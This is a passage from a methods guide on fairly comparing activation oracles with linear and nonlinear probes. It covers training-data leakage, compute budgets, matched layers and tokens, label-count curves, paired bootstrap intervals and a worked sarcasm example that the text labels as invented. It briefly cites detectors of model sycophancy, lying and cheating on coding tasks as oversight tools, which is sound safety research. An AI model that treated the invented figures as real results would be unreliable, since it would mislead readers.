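| Retrained once with the dataset left out | None | 10 H100-hours | 90 H200-hours | How well the training recipe works on a dataset it didn't include |
| Retrained in each of five folds | Those in the other four folds | 50 H100-hours | 450 H200-hours | How well the recipe works when it includes the probe's labels |

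**A frozen decoder** is the natural choice for someone deciding whether to use a released oracle. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested a frozen activation oracle, trained by another team, on Qwen3.6-27B. The paper compared it with its main subject, an "observer", which is a copy of the target model with extra training to answer questions about its own behaviour. It did not include a linear probe. Across five tests of behaviours such as sycophancy and lying, the oracle averaged an AUROC of 0.796 and the observer averaged 0.907.

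The paper describes all its tests as unlike the observer's training data, but the oracle was trained on different data, so this doesn't show that the tests are unlike the oracle's training data too. One of the tests, on cheating in coding tasks, came from the same work as the oracle. This shows why the first step of the firewall has to include the baselines, though it isn't evidence of leakage.

**Leaving a dataset out** is useful when new data would be hard to collect, or when the researcher wants to know how much earlier exposure helped. Suppose a released oracle scores 0.90 on SST-2 and one retrained without SST-2 scores 0.82. The released oracle may have memorised test items, but it has also had legitimate practice at judging film reviews, and either could contribute to the 0.08 difference. To separate the two effects, the researcher could train a third oracle, keeping SST-2's official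 training set in the data and leaving out only its test set. If this oracle scored 0.89, practice would account for most of the difference.

Part of any such difference may be due to the random seed, since training with different seeds produces different decoders. Bauer and colleagues trained their main recipes with three seeds each for this reason. Retraining the decoder also doesn't change what data the base model saw in pretraining.

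Karvonen and colleagues didn't retrain an oracle with a single dataset left out. The oracle they trained only on system-prompt questions comes close, since it never saw SST-2 or the other classification datasets. But it also wasn't trained on context prediction, so comparing it with the full oracle can't isolate the effect of SST-2.

**Retraining the decoder in every fold** trains it on the same labels as the probe and keeps each held-out fold out of its training data. Five runs are feasible for a small model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* trained 21 oracles on Qwen3-8B activations, at about 18 hours each on an older A100 GPU, or roughly 380 hours in all. 450 GPU-hours would take just under five days on the four H200s that Karvonen and colleagues used for Llama.

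Tuning requires more compute. If the researcher tries three learning rates in each fold, scores them on a validation set, and then trains a final decoder for that fold, five folds require 20 runs, or 200 H100-hours for Qwen3-8B. The trial runs could be shorter, since Bauer and colleagues saw most of the improvement on their tests within the first 10% of training.

### Adapting only part of the decoder

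Fully retraining the decoder in every fold makes sense when the evaluation dataset is a large part of the training mixture, as SST-2 is with 48,000 examples. With a dataset of 100 prompts, it wastes nearly all the compute. The 80 training prompts in each fold would make up less than 0.01% of a million-example mixture, and the decoder might learn almost nothing from them.

A design that uses less compute is to train one decoder without the evaluation dataset, copy it for each fold, and adapt a small part of each copy to that fold's training labels. The adapted part could be the cut-off for a "yes", a linear layer on the decoder's output, or a new set of LoRA matrices. For Qwen3-8B, this takes about 10 H100-hours plus five short fits.

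This is enough if the fixed part has had no contact with the evaluation groups. If it has learned their labels, a new layer on top can use those labels, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

An oracle's LoRA matrices are a small fraction of its weights, but they contain everything it has learned from activation training. Deleting them and training new ones from the base model removes the oracle's exposure to the earlier training data. Continuing to train the old matrices does not, and a researcher can't rely on it to erase the old labels. Bauer and colleagues found that training on one task at a time made oracles much worse at tasks outside the current group, but an oracle that scores lower on a task may still have memorised some of the answers. They recommend drawing at least 10% of the data at every stage from other tasks, which would also help to preserve an oracle's general abilities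 during adaptation.

The order of fitting also matters. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes an interface that translates different models' activations into a shared form. The researchers froze the interface before fitting linear probes to its output, so the probe labels couldn't influence it through that fitting. They also used the same fixed penalty for every probe and tuned no cut-offs. The probes' test texts could still overlap with the texts used to train the interface, so a similar experiment would need to check for that.

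### The same activations, tokens and layers

The choice of inputs can reverse a decoder's ranking against another method. In the earlier test, which involved explaining why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning, Bauer and colleagues raised the oracle's score from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 by giving it 50 activations instead of one. With one activation, the oracle did worse than an ordinary Qwen3-8B that had the full text. It matched that model with about 20 activations and beat it with 50.

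The probe should therefore use the same tokens and layers as the oracle. Because norm-matching removes each activation's length from the oracle's input, the researcher can also scale every activation to length 1 before fitting the probe. Running the probe with and without this scaling shows whether the length matters.

Giving the decoder the same inputs as the probe can put it at a disadvantage if those inputs are unlike the ones it trained on. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles classified texts about equally well from layers between 25% and 75% of the way through the target model, but much worse from layers at 0% and 10%, which were not part of their training. A probe fitted at an early layer does not have this disadvantage. To compare how much each readout extracts from given activations, the researcher should therefore pick matched inputs within the decoder's trained range.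 A separate comparison can let each readout use whichever inputs work best on the validation data, to show which works better in practice.

Karvonen and colleagues' held-out classification tests did not include a linear probe, but they would be a good place to add one. The oracle received one activation per text, from a fixed position, so a linear probe could use exactly the same vector. Four of the seven datasets came from an earlier study of probing.

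The decoder and the probe also need comparable scores. For a yes/no question, the decoder's score can be the difference between the log-probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no", which can be used to compute AUROC just like a probe's weighted sum. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports a best mean AUROC of 0.907 for its observer when scored by answer probabilities, but 0.823 when the observer reasoned first and then stated a percentage. The researchers think the coarser answer format explains most of the gap, although the two figures also come from different training setups.

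### Counting labels and separating capacity from training

The decoder's main attraction is that it can answer without labelled examples of the task, but a comparison at one dataset size hides this. The researcher can instead fit the probe on increasing numbers of labelled groups, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300, and plot its score against the number of groups. A frozen decoder appears as a horizontal line on this plot. The point where the probe's curve crosses that line is the number of labelled groups a user would need for the probe to become the better choice.

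Each smaller training set should consist of whole groups. *LatentQA* did this when measuring the effect of dataset size on its decoder, sampling a quarter or a half of the controls instead of a random share of the question-answer pairs. Ten related prompts may give a probe little more information than one, so a curve based on randomly sampled rows would misstate how much labelling the task needs. The researcher should also repeat the small draws several times, since a probe fitted to ten groups depends heavily on which ten are chosen.

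Labels used to make choices about a decoder, such as how to word its question, count as data the decoder has used, even though its weights haven't changed. If the researcher picks the wording using 40 labelled groups, the probe should be allowed to train on those groups too.

A nonlinear probe, trained from scratch in each fold, helps explain a decoder's lead. It can compute functions that a weighted sum can't, but it has no earlier training. If it matches the decoder, extra computing capacity is enough to explain the lead. If the decoder still scores higher, its earlier training may be responsible, or the nonlinear probe may have had too few labels to use its capacity. If the probe's label curve is still rising at the largest dataset size, that suggests more labels would narrow the gap. A small hidden layer is a sensible start, since ten units matched the accuracy of 1,000 in the earlier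 part-of-speech tests.

Another control is to add new LoRA matrices to the decoder's base model and train them only on the fold's labels. This readout has the same size and language pretraining as the decoder, but no earlier training in reading activations. If the full decoder performs better, that earlier training probably helped.

Training other models on the decoder's data can show how much the data contribute on their own. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* gave the observer's training examples to two larger models from other families, which could see the target model's text but not its internal state. Their AUROCs averaged 0.684 and 0.647, compared with 0.907 for the observer, so the training data alone didn't produce the observer's score. The larger models also differed from the observer in other ways, so access to the internal state may not explain the whole gap.

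### Intervals for the difference

When both readouts answer the same items, the researcher can estimate the uncertainty in their difference with a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw groups at random with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test set. Some groups will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Compute both readouts' AUROCs on the drawn groups, and subtract one from the other.
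3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

With cross-validation, the researcher draws groups within each fold, computes both AUROCs there, and averages over the folds.

Pairing helps because items that are hard for one readout are often hard for the other. The standard error of a difference between scores A and B is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r · SE(A) · SE(B))

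where r is the correlation between the errors in the two estimates. Suppose the decoder's AUROC has a standard error of 0.025, the probe's has one of 0.03, and r is 0.75. The standard error of the difference is then 0.02. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give 0.039, and an interval nearly twice as wide.

Drawing individual answers instead of groups makes the interval too narrow. In their held-out classification tests, Karvonen and colleagues asked about each of a dataset's 250 examples three times, with randomly chosen wordings. That gives 750 answers, but an oracle that misreads an activation will tend to get all three wrong. For an average such as accuracy, the effective number of independent answers is

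n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of answers, m the number per group, and ρ the correlation between answers in the same group. If ρ is 0.8, the 750 answers are worth about 288 independent ones.

Small test sets produce wide confidence intervals. The test of cheating on coding tasks in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* has only 40 items. If half of them are positive and all are independent, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.07, so modest differences between methods on that test are weak evidence that one is better.

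The bootstrap also treats the fitted readouts as fixed, so it leaves out variation from different training examples, fold assignments or random seeds. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds gives some idea of this variation for the probe, and training with several seeds does the same for a decoder.

### A worked comparison

This example and its numbers are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a released activation oracle for Qwen3-8B detects sarcasm in film reviews better than a linear probe does. The oracle's training data include SST-2, so it was trained on film reviews, but only to classify whether they are favourable.

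The researcher commissions reviews of 250 recent films, one per film, with two rewordings of each. The three texts for each film form one group. The researcher searches the oracle's training data, finds that the reviews of ten films closely follow SST-2 snippets, and removes all 30 texts for those films. Of the remaining 240 films, 40 go into a validation set and 200 into a locked test set, which is divided into five folds of 40. Half the films in each fold have sarcastic reviews.

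The researcher tries three question wordings and three layers on the validation films, then chooses "Is this review sarcastic?", layer 18 and the last 20 tokens. The oracle and a small nonlinear probe, which combines attention with ten hidden units, each receive all 20 activations, while the linear probe receives their average. In each fold, the probes can train on 200 films (the 160 in the other folds and the 40 validation films), and the researcher sets their penalties by nested cross-validation.

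The researcher also spends 10 H100-hours training an oracle without SST-2, and scores every readout once.

| Readout | Labelled films used | AUROC | Lead over linear probe with 200 films (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 10 | 0.61 | – |
| Linear probe | 50 | 0.72 | – |
| Linear probe | 200 | 0.80 | – |
| Nonlinear probe | 50 | 0.71 | – |
| Nonlinear probe | 200 | 0.85 | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) |
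| Released oracle | 40, for choices only | 0.87 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.11) |
| Oracle retrained without SST-2 | 40, for choices only | 0.86 | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) |

The released oracle is better than the linear probe on these films, even when the probe has 200 labelled examples. Without pairing, the interval for its lead would have been about −0.01 to 0.15, and the researcher couldn't have ruled out a tie. Retraining the oracle without SST-2 lowered its score by only 0.01, so exposure to that dataset explains little of the lead, unless the random seed used in retraining happened to raise the score.

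The oracle's earlier training isn't needed to explain the lead either. The nonlinear probe, which had no such training, came within 0.01 of the retrained oracle, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.05 for the difference. The nonlinear probe may have benefited from its hidden units or from having 20 separate activations instead of their average. Testing a linear attention probe on the same 20 activations would help distinguish these explanations. The oracle's clearest advantage is that it needed far fewer labels. The nonlinear probe's score was still rising between 50 and 200 films, so the probe might overtake the oracle with more labels.

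The table lists the conclusions that other results would have supported. It applies only if the firewall kept the decoder separate from the evaluation data and text-only and no-activation controls showed that the decoder needed the activations.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The released decoder beats the linear probe, but the decoder retrained without the dataset doesn't | The left-out data account for the lead, through memorised items, practice on similar ones, or both. |
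| The retrained decoder and a fresh nonlinear probe beat the linear probe by similar amounts | A more flexible readout is enough to explain the lead. |
| The retrained decoder beats both probes after their label curves have levelled off | The decoder's earlier training or stored knowledge probably helps in a way that more labels for these probes wouldn't replace. |
| The decoder leads only when the probes have few labels | The decoder saves labelling, but a probe with enough labels does as well or better. |
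| The linear probe beats the decoder | The activations contain usable information that the decoder missed with this question and these inputs. |
| The interval for the difference includes zero | The test doesn't establish a ranking, though a narrow interval can rule out a large lead for either readout. |
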